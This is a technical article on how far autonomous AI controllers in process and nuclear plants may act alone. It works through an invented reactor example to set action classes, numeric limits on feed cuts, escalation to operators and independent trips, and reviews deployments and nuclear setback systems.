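# Emergency escalation from autonomous industrial AI to human operators: limits on automatic action, interruption and handover

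## How an industrial plant is controlled, and where an AI controller fits

Reactors, cooling plants, drilling rigs and power equipment run under automatic control for most of the day, while a few operators watch from a control room and step in when something looks wrong. On top of these controls, companies are now adding learned models, and lately language models, that adjust how the plant runs. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes most industrial AI as still advisory, with an operator or engineer making the final decision. He expects plants to move towards giving it more authority because of the prospect of lower energy use, higher output and smaller crews. He bases these views on 45 years in process automation rather than on survey data.

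Once an AI controller can change the plant by itself, the plant's owner has to decide whether it should act, ask a person, or hand over control in an emergency. Escalation means passing a situation or a decision from the controller to a person. It has to fit into a plant that already has several layers of control and protection, which engineers built on the assumption that each layer will sometimes fail.

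### The layers of control and protection

The conventional control loop is the lowest layer of plant control. A sensor measures a temperature, pressure, level or flow. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, its target value, and moves a valve or changes a pump's speed to bring the reading back to the setpoint. For example, a loop that holds a storage tank at 80 °C opens the cooling-water valve a little when the reading reaches 81 °C. Engineers call the collection of loops the basic process control system. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003), defines it as a system that runs the process in the desired manner but performs no safety function with a rated reliability.

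When a value drifts further than the control loops can correct, an alarm alerts the operator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says an alarm should signal something that needs timely action or assessment, and should not sound for matters that don't deserve the operator's attention. The alarm protects the plant only if the operator responds, and responding takes time. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. It cites industry guidance that allows the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes wherever a plant's safety depends on the alarm.

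Interlocks and trips act without human input. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an equipment action when a stated condition holds. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. A trip immediately shuts down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. An interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, whereas HSE advises that a trip should stay in force until someone resets it, unless the designers can justify otherwise. The plant therefore has to be restarted after a trip.

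Engineers put the trips that guard against serious harm in a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and is used only to bring the plant to a safe state. IEC grades each of the system's functions at one of four safety integrity levels, according to how rarely it fails when needed. Level 4, the highest, is so hard to achieve and maintain that IEC tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can.

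Physical protection comes last. A relief valve opens without software, electricity or an operator when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the valve's spring. If material escapes anyway, bunds (low walls around tanks), drains and the site's emergency plan limit the damage.

Designers commonly assume the failure rates below. The rates for the relief valve, and in part those for ordinary control, come from a book on layers of protection published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). They are meant for screening, and the relief valve figures assume a valve that is properly sized, inspected and maintained.

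| Layer | What it does | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | Holds each setpoint | About 1 in 10, and designers may claim no better (IEC, AIChE) |
| Alarm and operator | Corrects what the loops cannot | 1 in 10 typically, 1 in 100 at best (HSE) |
| Safety instrumented system | Trips the equipment at a limit | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 at level 1, ten times lower at each further level (IEC) |
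| Relief valve | Vents excess pressure | 1 in 100 (AIChE) |

If the layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. If an operator fails 1 time in 10, a trip 1 time in 100 and a relief valve 1 time in 100, all three would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. But a single cause can disable more than one layer, which makes joint failure more likely. IEC gives the example of solids that plug both a relief valve and the sensors of the safety instrumented system, even though the two share no electronics. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, according to Akintoye and Harrow, a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding. The separate safety switch then failed to stop the incoming fuel, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

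### The place of the AI controller

An AI controller is a learned or language-model system that proposes or makes changes to a plant's setpoints or operating mode, above the conventional control loops. It might lower the feed to a reactor by 5%, raise a temperature target by two degrees or bring a standby chiller into service. The loops then carry out the change as they would if an operator had entered it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) places its language-model agents at this level, leaves the loops unchanged and keeps the agents subordinate to the interlocks and the safety instrumented system.

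For safety purposes, this makes the AI controller part of ordinary control. IEC requires designers to claim a risk reduction factor below 10 for ordinary control, and forbids them to assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The cap on risk reduction comes with a warning that part of the control system may itself start the emergency, which is particularly relevant to a system that can move several setpoints at once.

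An AI controller can therefore make a plant more dangerous without changing its protection system. If a trip fails 1 time in 100 and the plant needs it once in ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. If mistakes by a new AI controller raise the need to once a year, that happens about once in 100 years. HSE expects designers to count this effect when they assess any control system, including one with no safety role.

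Engineers normally keep an AI controller out of the safety instrumented system, which runs the trips. The most durable reason is independence, and Koelemij's rule is that a control function should not be its own last layer of protection. If a false temperature reading led an AI controller to overheat a reactor, and the controller also ran the trip, the same reading would keep it from shutting the reactor down. Koelemij would bar AI from changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing safeguards. The IEC takes much the same position on control systems of every kind. A control system that does not itself meet the safety standard must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system.

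The other reason is that, to claim level 2, a designer needs evidence that a function fails no more than 1 time in 100. With fixed logic, engineers can check the output for every combination of inputs. Nobody can do that for a large learned model, and Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical use. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, does not recommend AI above level 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Government guidance in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

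None of this permanently rules out AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report, covers AI inside a safety function as well as the more usual arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that an AI system controls. Standards bodies are now turning that material into a multi-part set of requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, sets out the scope of the first part. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. Better methods of proof might one day justify using a learned model in some safety functions, but not giving the same model control of both the setpoints and the trip, because the two need to be independent however good the model is.

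### An invented plant with 20 minutes to spare

How much time there is to ask a person depends on how fast conditions in the plant change. An invented example is a small plant consisting of a stirred reactor, a vessel in which a continuous feed reacts and gives off heat while a cooling system removes the heat.

- At full feed the reaction makes 2,000 kW of heat, and the heat follows any change in feed at once.
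- In normal running the cooling removes 2,000 kW, so the temperature holds steady.
- The vessel and its contents have a thermal mass of 40,000 kJ/K, meaning that 40,000 kJ of surplus heat warms them by one kelvin (one degree Celsius).
- The trip acts at 15 K above the normal temperature.

Now a fault in the cooling system cuts heat removal from 2,000 to 1,500 kW. The feed continues, and the surplus stays in the vessel:

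Surplus heat = 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 kW, or 500 kJ every second

Temperature rise = 500 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0125 K a second, or 0.75 K a minute

Time until the trip = 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 minutes

Those 20 minutes are the time available, meaning the time from the onset of a fault until a limit is crossed if nobody acts. Engineers use several similar terms, which differ in the limit they refer to and in when the clock starts. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, separates the time to trip, which ends at the trip setting, from the process safety time, which continues until the equipment fails or reaches its design limit. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, the users' association that also publishes the alarm guidance, likewise starts the clock at the initial failure. Akintoye and Harrow start theirs at the alarm setting, because they want to know how much time the operator gets. In the invented plant, the 20 minutes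 run from the cooling fault to the trip. The operator gets less than that, because the alarm sounds only after the temperature has risen from normal to the alarm setting, which takes 80 seconds per kelvin.

The calculation also overestimates the time available, because a real reaction would speed up as it warmed and release still more heat. By a common rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10 K. If the heat output did the same, with enough unreacted material to sustain it and the cooling stuck at 1,500 kW, the trip would come after about 7 minutes. This is why Akintoye and Harrow use a division like the one above only as a first estimate, then check it against a dynamic simulation. They tried the method on a column that recovers xylene, looking at a hot compressor discharge, rising column pressure and a falling liquid level. In all three cases the time was well below the recommended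 20 to 30 minutes, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as a safety layer for any of them.

### What the design has to decide

If no one intervenes, the trip shuts the reactor down after 20 minutes. But waiting for the trip uses up the whole margin, and the outcome then depends on the trip working. Shutting down can also do harm. IEC points out that a process may have to pass through intermediate states to reach a safe one, and that some processes are safe only under continuous control. Operators know this, and when a fault occurs they generally try to reach a safe operating mode without setting off a shutdown, as Vyas and colleagues describe.

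An AI controller can act faster than an operator. If it cuts the feed ten seconds after the cooling fault, the reactor has warmed by about an eighth of a kelvin. If an operator takes ten minutes to detect and understand the fault, decide what to do and act, the reactor has warmed by 7.5 K, half the distance to the trip. But the operator may know that a fitter will have the cooling pump running again in five minutes, or that the unit downstream cannot take a sudden drop in flow. People often share such facts by radio or at shift change without entering them in the plant's data. A design that relies only on the controller's speed can't use this knowledge, but there may not be enough time to wait for the operator in every case.

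The designer has to answer three questions, and it pays to answer them separately.

Limits on automatic action determine what the AI controller may do alone. For the reactor, they cover whether the controller may cut the feed, by how much and how quickly, and whether it may ever stop the reactor.

The rule has to specify when the AI controller must ask the operator, as well as which kinds of decision need a person. A request that reaches the operator 15 minutes into the fault leaves five minutes for a decision, a fraction of the time the alarm guidance allows.

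The operator may be busy with another alarm or away from the screen when the AI controller asks for approval. Designers can easily forget to specify what the controller should do if nobody answers, because a rule such as "ask before cutting the feed" looks complete. In the invented plant, if the controller asks and waits but gets no answer, the temperature keeps rising by 0.75 K a minute and the reactor trips without anyone having chosen that outcome.

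## Deciding what the system may do without asking

A permission such as "the AI may adjust the reactor" is too broad to be safe, because trimming the feed by 2% and stopping the reactor are both adjustments. The designer has to list the actions the AI controller could take and put each one in a class:

- Act freely: the controller makes the change and writes it to a log.
- Act and report: it makes the change and tells the operator straight away.
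- Ask first: it proposes the change and waits for permission.
- Never: it has no way to make the change, even if someone approves.

Engineers enforce "never" by giving the controller no write access to the item. An instruction in a language model's prompt is a poor substitute, since the model may not follow it. People can still change the item through the plant's ordinary procedures.

### Four tests for each action

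The designer can start by asking whether the action is reversible. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) sets out a scale of autonomy for company IT systems and, at one level, limits independent decisions to "predefined, reversible scopes". Reversing an action is harder in a plant than in software, because the plant does not return to its earlier state as soon as a setpoint is restored. If the controller wrongly raises the feed and warms the invented reactor by 5 K, restoring the feed stops the warming, but the cooling system must still remove the extra heat.

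The next two tests are the harm that follows if the action is wrong and the harm that follows if it comes late. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), from the Norwegian Research Centre, describes a case where they conflict. Drilling too fast can leave rock cuttings in the hole, while drilling too slowly leaves the bare walls of the well unprotected for longer. The researchers' system therefore looks for the series of actions with the lowest expected time to the target depth:

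Expected time = time the actions take + sum over possible incidents of (probability × time to recover)

An aggressive plan shortens the first term and lengthens the second. The method works as long as every harm can be measured as lost time. Injuries can't be, so the designer should judge serious harm by the worst credible outcome rather than the average.

The last test is whether anyone can measure the action's effect. After a feed cut, the flow meter responds within seconds and the temperature within minutes, so a mistake shows up while there is still time to correct it.

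The table applies the tests to the invented plant.

| Action | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Harm if late | Measurable effect? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cooling-water temperature by 0.5 K | Within minutes | Negligible | Negligible | Yes | Act freely |
| Cut the feed by a few percent | Within minutes | Some lost output | A trip within 20 minutes | Yes | Act and report |
| Raise the feed again after a fault | Not the added heat | Reactor warms towards the trip | Some lost output | Yes | Ask first |
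| Stop the reactor | Only by a restart | Long loss of output, upset downstream | Small while the trip works | Yes | Ask first |
| Change the trip setting | Not once an emergency has begun | A lost layer of protection | None | Only in an emergency | Never |

Cutting the feed and raising it use the same setpoint but fall into different classes, so a permission must specify the direction of the change as well as the equipment. The trip setting fails the last test badly because a wrong value looks the same as a right one until the plant needs the trip.

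Some actions fit none of the classes. Dumping the contents of an overheating reactor into a quench tank ruins the material and cannot be undone, but the vessel might burst after even a short delay. If the controller acts alone, the outcome depends on a learned model's judgement, and if it asks an operator, the answer may come too late. An automatic safety trip should handle such cases instead.

### The form of a pre-authorised limit

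Pre-authorised limits are the written bounds within which the AI controller may act without asking. Software cannot enforce a limit as vague as "cut the feed by a few percent", but the limits can be written as a set of inequalities. Let *c* be the size of a proposed cut, in percentage points of full feed. The controller may make the cut only if every inequality in the table holds.

| What the line bounds | General form | Feed cuts in the invented plant |
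|---|---|---|
| Plant state | Current state is on the permitted list | Reactor on line, not starting up or shutting down, with working flow and temperature sensors |
| Change | *c* ≤ largest single cut | *c* ≤ 2 points |
| Rate | *c* ÷ time taken to move the setpoint ≤ highest rate | ≤ 2 points a minute |
| Total | Cuts already made in the time window + *c* ≤ highest total | ≤ 10 points in any 60 minutes |
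| Duration | Time since the first cut ≤ longest duration | ≤ 60 minutes below the operator's setpoint |
| Confirmation | Time since a person last confirmed the limit ≤ longest interval | ≤ 12 hours |

If any line fails, the cut moves from "act and report" to "ask first". The 10-point figure is valid only if the unit downstream can absorb that much loss of flow without an operator's help.

Designers are most likely to leave out the limit on total change, because the limits on the size and rate of each change seem to make it unnecessary. Suppose the controller cuts the feed by 2 percentage points every six minutes, taking a minute over each cut. Every cut satisfies the limits on size and rate. After an hour, ten cuts have reduced the feed by 20 points to 80%, and the reactor makes 400 kW less heat, although nobody has approved a change larger than 2 points. A temperature sensor that drifts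 slowly upwards could cause this, since each reading would be slightly too high and each small cut would seem justified. With a limit of 10 points on total change, the sixth cut fails the check because it would bring the total to 12, and the controller has to ask for approval.

The total should count every cut the controller has made, even if the operator has since raised the feed. Otherwise, by raising the feed, the operator would allow the controller to cut it again.

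A limit on the total change over a moving window still allows a large change if it happens slowly. Cutting the feed by ten percentage points every hour would halve it in five hours. The limit on duration prevents this, because after 60 minutes the controller may not cut the feed further until a person has looked at the situation. In the meantime, the controller should hold the feed where it is, since restoring it automatically would add heat to a reactor that may still have a fault.

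The 12-hour confirmation period lasts one shift, so each incoming operator can tighten the limit on days when the downstream unit can't lose even 10 points.

### Published levels of autonomy

Ready-made scales grade automation by level. The best-known early scale has ten levels and dates from 1978, according to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024). Process plants mostly use a scale from 0 to 5. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* models its version on self-driving cars. In this version, operators lead at levels 0 to 2, the autonomous system leads at levels 3 and 4, and nobody needs to intervene at level 5.

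The most detailed scale of autonomy levels for process plants comes from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use automation equipment. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, defines the scale's upper levels. At level 3, selected process units are semi-autonomous, and people must intervene "when outside defined operating conditions". At level 4, selected units run by themselves between planned shutdowns, and at level 5 all units do.

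These definitions describe whole units and plants, but a controller needs permission for particular actions. A reactor at level 3 could reasonably have all four classes of action at once, from cooling-water adjustments the controller can make without reporting them to a trip setting it can't change. The level 3 definition also doesn't specify how far the controller may go within the defined conditions, or what it should do after leaving them while it waits for a person. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) comes closer to a list of permissions. At level 3 of its scale, ground software may carry out its own plans for handling faults but must submit whole-mission plans for approval.

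The order of the levels also may not match the order in which a controller needs each capability. In a worked example by Litjens and colleagues, a chemical plant gains the ability to recognise its own state, such as startup or normal running, on the way to level 4, and fallback strategies for failed instruments only on the way to level 5. An AI controller that may cut the feed needs both from the start, because the limit on its actions depends on the plant's state and on working sensors.

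The levels give inconsistent results even as a measure of progress. ACHEMA, a trade fair for the process industries, reports in its trend survey that most participants in a poll at NAMUR's November 2025 conference put themselves at level 2. It also cites a Schneider Electric report of March 2026 in which 400 energy and chemical executives rated their organisations at 3.52 out of 5 on average. The two groups were different and may have used different scales, but a permission to act can't be based on a number this imprecise. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* cites a harsher criticism from 2013, that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. That criticism goes too far for investment planning, where a shared vocabulary is useful, but it is fair if someone proposes to configure a controller by entering a level.

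### What working plants let AI change

The longest-running publicly known example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant at the time, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Operators had been setting two valves by hand because conventional control could not handle sudden changes in the weather. Yokogawa, an automation company, supplied a controller based on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the controller ran the valves for 35 days from 17 January 2022 and that the product met its specifications (Yokogawa, 2022).

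The controller had more direct access than the AI controllers discussed so far, because it set the valve positions itself, with no conventional loop in between to hold a setpoint. The companies gave it that access in stages. They trained it on a simulator, checked it against past and live data, and had operators type its proposed valve settings into the control system before connecting it directly. The existing interlocks stayed in force throughout.

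ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after nearly a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in the column, not steam use across the whole site.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that their AI model works within 5% of the target liquid level and that they can stop it and return to normal control. They mention no separate limit on how far or how fast it may move the valves. One of them recalls that several operators phoned during the 35-day trial to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Operators should have had written limits that answered this question before the trial began.

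Later projects cover more of the plant. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents run the unit that removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas with a circulating solvent called amine. According to ACHEMA, they adjust the temperature, the amine concentration and the circulation rate. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks and safety functions remained intact beneath the agents. When several agents act on one unit, a limit on the total has to apply to their combined actions. Otherwise, five agents that could each take off 10 points could together take off 50.

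ACHEMA describes two more plants under direct AI or autonomous control. At Covestro's polyester plant in Dormagen, Germany, AI has run one production line since June 2024, from accepting orders to logistics, and adjusts control parameters by itself. SOCAR Carbamide, a fertiliser plant, reports 21% higher throughput and 24% better gas efficiency, partly from autonomous process control.

Those systems mainly optimise normal running. Honeywell's pilot at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, is closer to emergency use because its agent handles abnormal situations. The software recommends corrective actions and sometimes executes them, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026). In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), written for Honeywell, Ford says the agent identified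 and corrected these situations "with minimal operator oversight". He also calls for explicit rules on what AI may recommend and what it may execute, but does not say what the rules at Borouge were.

The evidence from the pilot is thin. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the January announcement, projects that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%. In June, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported that Borouge still had to assess whether to extend the technology to other facilities.

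Other companies leave the decision to people. Evonik Oxeno uses AI models at Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions, such as those for separating 1-butene, a chemical raw material. Evonik says the operator makes the final decision and reports that the first applications used about 6% less steam. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the company is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell's software only issues warnings. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports five successful forecasts, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Ford, describing the same software, says it gives up to 10 minutes' warning.

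Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell or run the systems, and they measure steam, output and downtime. None of these accounts includes how often the controller reached its limits or how often its actions turned out to be wrong, which a designer would want to know when deciding how much authority to grant it.

### When the limit forbids the right action

Engineers usually write limits when nothing is wrong, and an emergency may call for something they ruled out. The invented plant shows that the objection is serious. When the cooling fault cuts heat removal to 1,500 kW, the feed has to fall to 75% to stop the warming, a cut of 25 points. The limit allows 10. At 2 points a minute, the controller reaches 90% feed after five minutes and has to stop there, with the reactor 3 K warmer:

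Surplus heat = 1,800 − 1,500 = 300 kW

Temperature rise = 300 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0075 K a second, or 0.45 K a minute

Time for the remaining 12 K = 12 ÷ 0.45 = about 27 minutes

The trip now comes after about 32 minutes instead of 20, but it still comes.

One reply is that the controller, which can calculate at the start that it needs 25 points, should ask for the other 15 immediately instead of first using up its own 10. The operator then has about half an hour, which meets the alarm guidance of 20 to 30 minutes. But this works only because the plant is slow. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 K, the permitted cuts delay the trip from about 7 minutes to about 8, and no reasonable design can count on an operator to respond in that time.

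For the faster case, the limit has to change with the state of the plant. In the drilling example, pulling the drill string upwards lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, which must not fall below the pressure of the fluids in the surrounding rock. The system continuously recalculates the highest safe speed from current conditions, raising or lowering the limit as they change, and replaces any faster command with a value of its own. The researchers tested their decision-making system on a simulated rig and assumed that a human driller would be available if it failed.

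The invented plant needs only a second set of numbers, for a state called "confirmed cooling fault":

| Bound on feed cuts | Ordinary limit | Confirmed cooling fault |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut | 2 points | 10 points |
| Rate | 2 points a minute | 10 points a minute |
| Total in 60 minutes | 10 points | 40 points |

The controller can now cut the feed to 75% in two and a half minutes, when the reactor has warmed by about 0.9 K. If the reaction speeds up as it warms, the controller has to cut about a third of the feed, and the temperature peaks about 1.4 K above normal. Raising the total limit to 40 points but leaving the rate at 5 points a minute would not have been enough, because the cuts would come too late to stop the faster reaction from warming further.

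A faulty sensor could unlock the wider limit, so the state should count as confirmed only when two independent measurements indicate it, such as a drop in cooling-water flow and a rise in reactor temperature. The wider limit also allows only cuts in feed, so if both measurements are wrong, the plant loses at most 40% of its feed for an hour, equal to 24 minutes of full production.

Nobody can write a separate limit for every emergency in advance. In an unforeseen emergency, the ordinary limit should stay in force while the controller calls an operator, with the automatic trip as a backup. The controller should not exceed its limits even when it rates the situation as serious, because the limits exist in case that rating is wrong. With a bad sensor, it could give a false emergency the same rating as a real one. Under this rule, some reactors will shut down that a larger cut would have kept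 running, and the owner has to accept the cost of restarting them.

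## Reducing load instead of shutting down

Load reduction is a controlled cut in throughput or power that leaves the equipment running. It often removes the danger at a much lower cost than a shutdown. In the invented plant, the AI controller may cut the feed by itself but has to ask before it stops the reactor, even though a stopped reactor needs no feed and makes little heat, while one at 70% feed still makes 1,400 kW. Engineers have given automatic systems similar authority for decades, in nuclear power stations and on ships. The designer has to know in which emergencies load reduction doesn't work.

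### Why stopping can do more harm than slowing down

Shutting equipment down can endanger people who depend on it. A cooling plant may serve a hospital, and a ship that loses its engine in a narrow channel can run aground. When a power station disconnects during a disturbance, the remaining stations have to carry its load. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012), a review for the Idaho National Laboratory, proposes that reactors keep running at low power and reconnect quickly, so that small disturbances don't grow into one like the grid collapse of 2003.

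Rapid cooling also strains metal. The surface of a thick vessel wall cools and tries to contract first, while the hotter metal beneath holds it in place. For steel that cannot contract at all, the stress after cooling by 100 K is roughly:

Stress = stiffness × contraction per kelvin × cooling = 200,000 MPa × 0.000012 × 100 = 240 MPa

Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about that stress. Real walls are only partly restrained and rarely cool so abruptly, but each shutdown and restart still uses up some of the metal's fatigue life. Reducing load to 70% usually changes the temperatures much less.

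A shutdown also depends on equipment that seldom has to work. At the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin, a steam valve failed to close after two separate trips in 2007. Each time, the reactor coolant cooled about 6 °C more than it should have before operators shut off the steam by hand. At Prairie Island in 2008, a backup feedwater pump started after a trip and stopped 42 seconds later. Quinn and colleagues include these cases in their review of reactor trips and list fewer demands on safety systems as one advantage of avoiding a trip.

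A false feed cut also loses less production than a false shutdown. Suppose the invented reactor takes eight hours to restart. A false cut loses at most 24 minutes of full production, so a false shutdown loses at least 20 times as much. If a bad sensor misled the controller once a month, false cuts would lose up to about five hours of production a year, while false shutdowns would lose four days and operators would have to restart the reactor 12 times.

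Even well-built protection systems stop plants unnecessarily. Of the 96 reactor trips that Quinn and colleagues examined closely, 16 came from the protection system itself, and 15 of those happened during testing or maintenance. A typical system trips the reactor when two of its four channels signal a trip. While a technician tests one channel, many plants leave it in the tripped state, so any one of the other three can stop the reactor. At Braidwood 2 in Illinois in 2009, a momentary spike on a second channel tripped the reactor during such a test.

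### How much riskier a restart is

Investigators agree that starting a plant is more dangerous than running it, but the published figures are less well supported than their frequent repetition suggests. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board says that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. It takes the figure from a 1995 industry guidebook, which relied on a 1992 survey of large property losses.

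CSB also says that half of all refining incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. That figure comes from a 2010 article in Chemical Processing, *Tame Your Transient Operations*, which uses a broad category that includes, for example, running a unit with a non-standard arrangement of equipment. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* reports an industry consensus that the share is about right, but says that updated data to confirm it are not readily available. If 10% of operating time produced half of the incidents, the hourly rate would be nine times as high as in the remaining 90%. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (Ebrahim and Luna, 2013) puts the share at about 65% and gives only "statistics" as its source.

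AIChE (2005) reports a much smaller share, based on an actual count. Three of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, or 8%, occurred during the startup of continuous process equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170. The count leaves out startups of batch processes, and investigators choose which accidents to examine, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of the overall share either.

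The reasons startup is dangerous are better established than the size of the danger. CSB (2005) explains that operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures while many activities go on at once and many automatic systems are under manual control. At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, a runaway reaction killed two people in 2008 during a restart after a long outage. The company had installed a new control system but had not tested and calibrated the equipment or adequately trained the operators to use the new system. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) still calls startup a particularly vulnerable time.

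A stopped plant is not always safe either. In 2002 a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after the company shut it down. Steam leaking through closed valves had slowly heated 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical left inside.

This evidence is a good reason to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, but it doesn't justify keeping a reactor running when it is about to burst, which is more dangerous than a restart.

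### The trip that makes the rule tolerable

An AI controller that may reduce load but not stop the equipment is acceptable only if an independent trip stays in force below it. Suppose the invented reactor has a cooling fault once a year, the controller's feed cut fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the three possible arrangements compare as follows:

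| Arrangement | How often a cooling fault goes unchecked |
|---|---|
| Feed cut only | Once in 10 years |
| Trip only | Once in 100 years |
| Feed cut, with the trip below it | Once in 1,000 years |

Adding load reduction to the trip makes the plant ten times safer, but using it instead of the trip makes the plant ten times more dangerous. Letting the controller delay or block the trip during a feed cut would in effect replace the trip too. The trip therefore has to act at its usual limit, even if the controller calculates that cutting the feed for another minute would be enough.

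After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve had stuck open, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted more reactor shutdowns in return for fewer relief valve openings. It changed the settings on reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox so that the reactors trip at a lower pressure and the relief valve opens at a higher one. According to Quinn and colleagues, the makers had given these reactors a fast control system that could keep them running through a large loss of electrical load. With the new settings, a complete loss of load trips the reactor if it was running above roughly 40 to 55% power.

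### Nuclear plants that cut their own power

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have an automatic power reduction called a setback. Koclas, in *Reactor Control and Simulation*, describes how it works:

1. About twice a second, a program compares ten parameters, among them steam pressure, feedwater level and local neutron flux, with fixed thresholds.
2. When one crosses its threshold, the program takes precedence over normal power control and lowers the power setpoint. In the two cases Koclas works through, the rate is 0.1% of full power a second, or 6 points a minute.
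3. At the end point, 60% in both cases, the program holds the power steady. If the reactor is already below 60%, the program doesn't raise it.

A cut from full power takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. A setback starts and clears at different thresholds. One triggered by uneven power across the core starts when the gap between the strongest and weakest outer zones exceeds 20% of full power, or when any zone passes 110%. It clears only when the gap is below 15% and every zone is below 105%. With a single threshold, a reading hovering near it would switch the setback on and off repeatedly.

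The 60% end point gives people time to act. Schwanke (2002) explains in *Effectiveness of Setback in Liquid Zone Control Pump Failures* that at this power the reactor is spatially stable, and any imbalance across the core grows slowly enough for an operator to correct by hand.

Schwanke's main subject is an event at Cernavoda 1 in Romania on 5 January 2001. Pumps failed that supply water to compartments in the core, where the water absorbs neutrons and its level trims the power. The plant's computer log recorded the sequence:

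| Seconds after the pressure fell | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Computers detect low pressure in the water supply |
| 2 | Valves close to keep water in the compartments, and a setback to 60% begins |
| 9 | The first of three trip channels registers high power |
| 19 | At least one pump has restarted |
| 22 | A second channel registers high power, and the reactor trips |
| 25 | The setback clears |

When the reactor tripped, the setback had been running for 20 seconds and lowered the setpoint by only 2 points. The plant's operators asked AECL, the company that designed the reactor, whether the setback would have been enough by itself. Schwanke simulated the failure with the trip disabled and the pumps left off. Power peaked at 100.21% after 17 seconds. At that moment, the most heavily loaded fuel channel would have had to reach 1.22 times its actual power for its fuel to begin to dry out and overheat.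 The margin then grew, and Schwanke concluded that the setback alone would have protected the fuel.

The simulation doesn't fully explain the event, because two real trip channels registered high power while the simulated total barely rose. A local rise in power near the detectors could account for the difference. Nobody in the control room could have done this analysis in 20 seconds. The trip was probably unnecessary, but it was still the correct response to the sensor readings.

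Some nuclear plants need a much faster reduction. A pressurised water reactor makes steam in separate vessels called steam generators, which pumps must keep supplied with water. If a main feedwater pump stops at full power, the water level falls quickly. Hwang and Ahn (1993), in *An Expanded Use of Reactor Power Cutback System to Avoid Reactor Trips*, describe a reactor power cutback system that keeps the reactor running after the plant loses one of two main feedwater pumps or its electrical load. It drops a few control rods into the core, whereas a trip drops them all.

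KEPCO and KHNP's *APR1400 Design Control Document Tier 2* (2018) gives the steps for a newer Korean reactor. The plant has three feedwater pumps, each able to supply 55% of the full flow. If one stops, the other two can still supply 110%, and ordinary control is enough. If two stop, only 55% remains, and the cutback system acts:

1. Two signals must both report the loss of the pumps. The system also acts on a large loss of electrical load, again only if two signals agree.
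2. One or two groups of rods, which a computer has already selected from the current power, rod positions and coolant temperatures, drop into the core together.
3. The turbine reduces its output to match the reactor.
4. The normal controls or the operator insert further rods if necessary.

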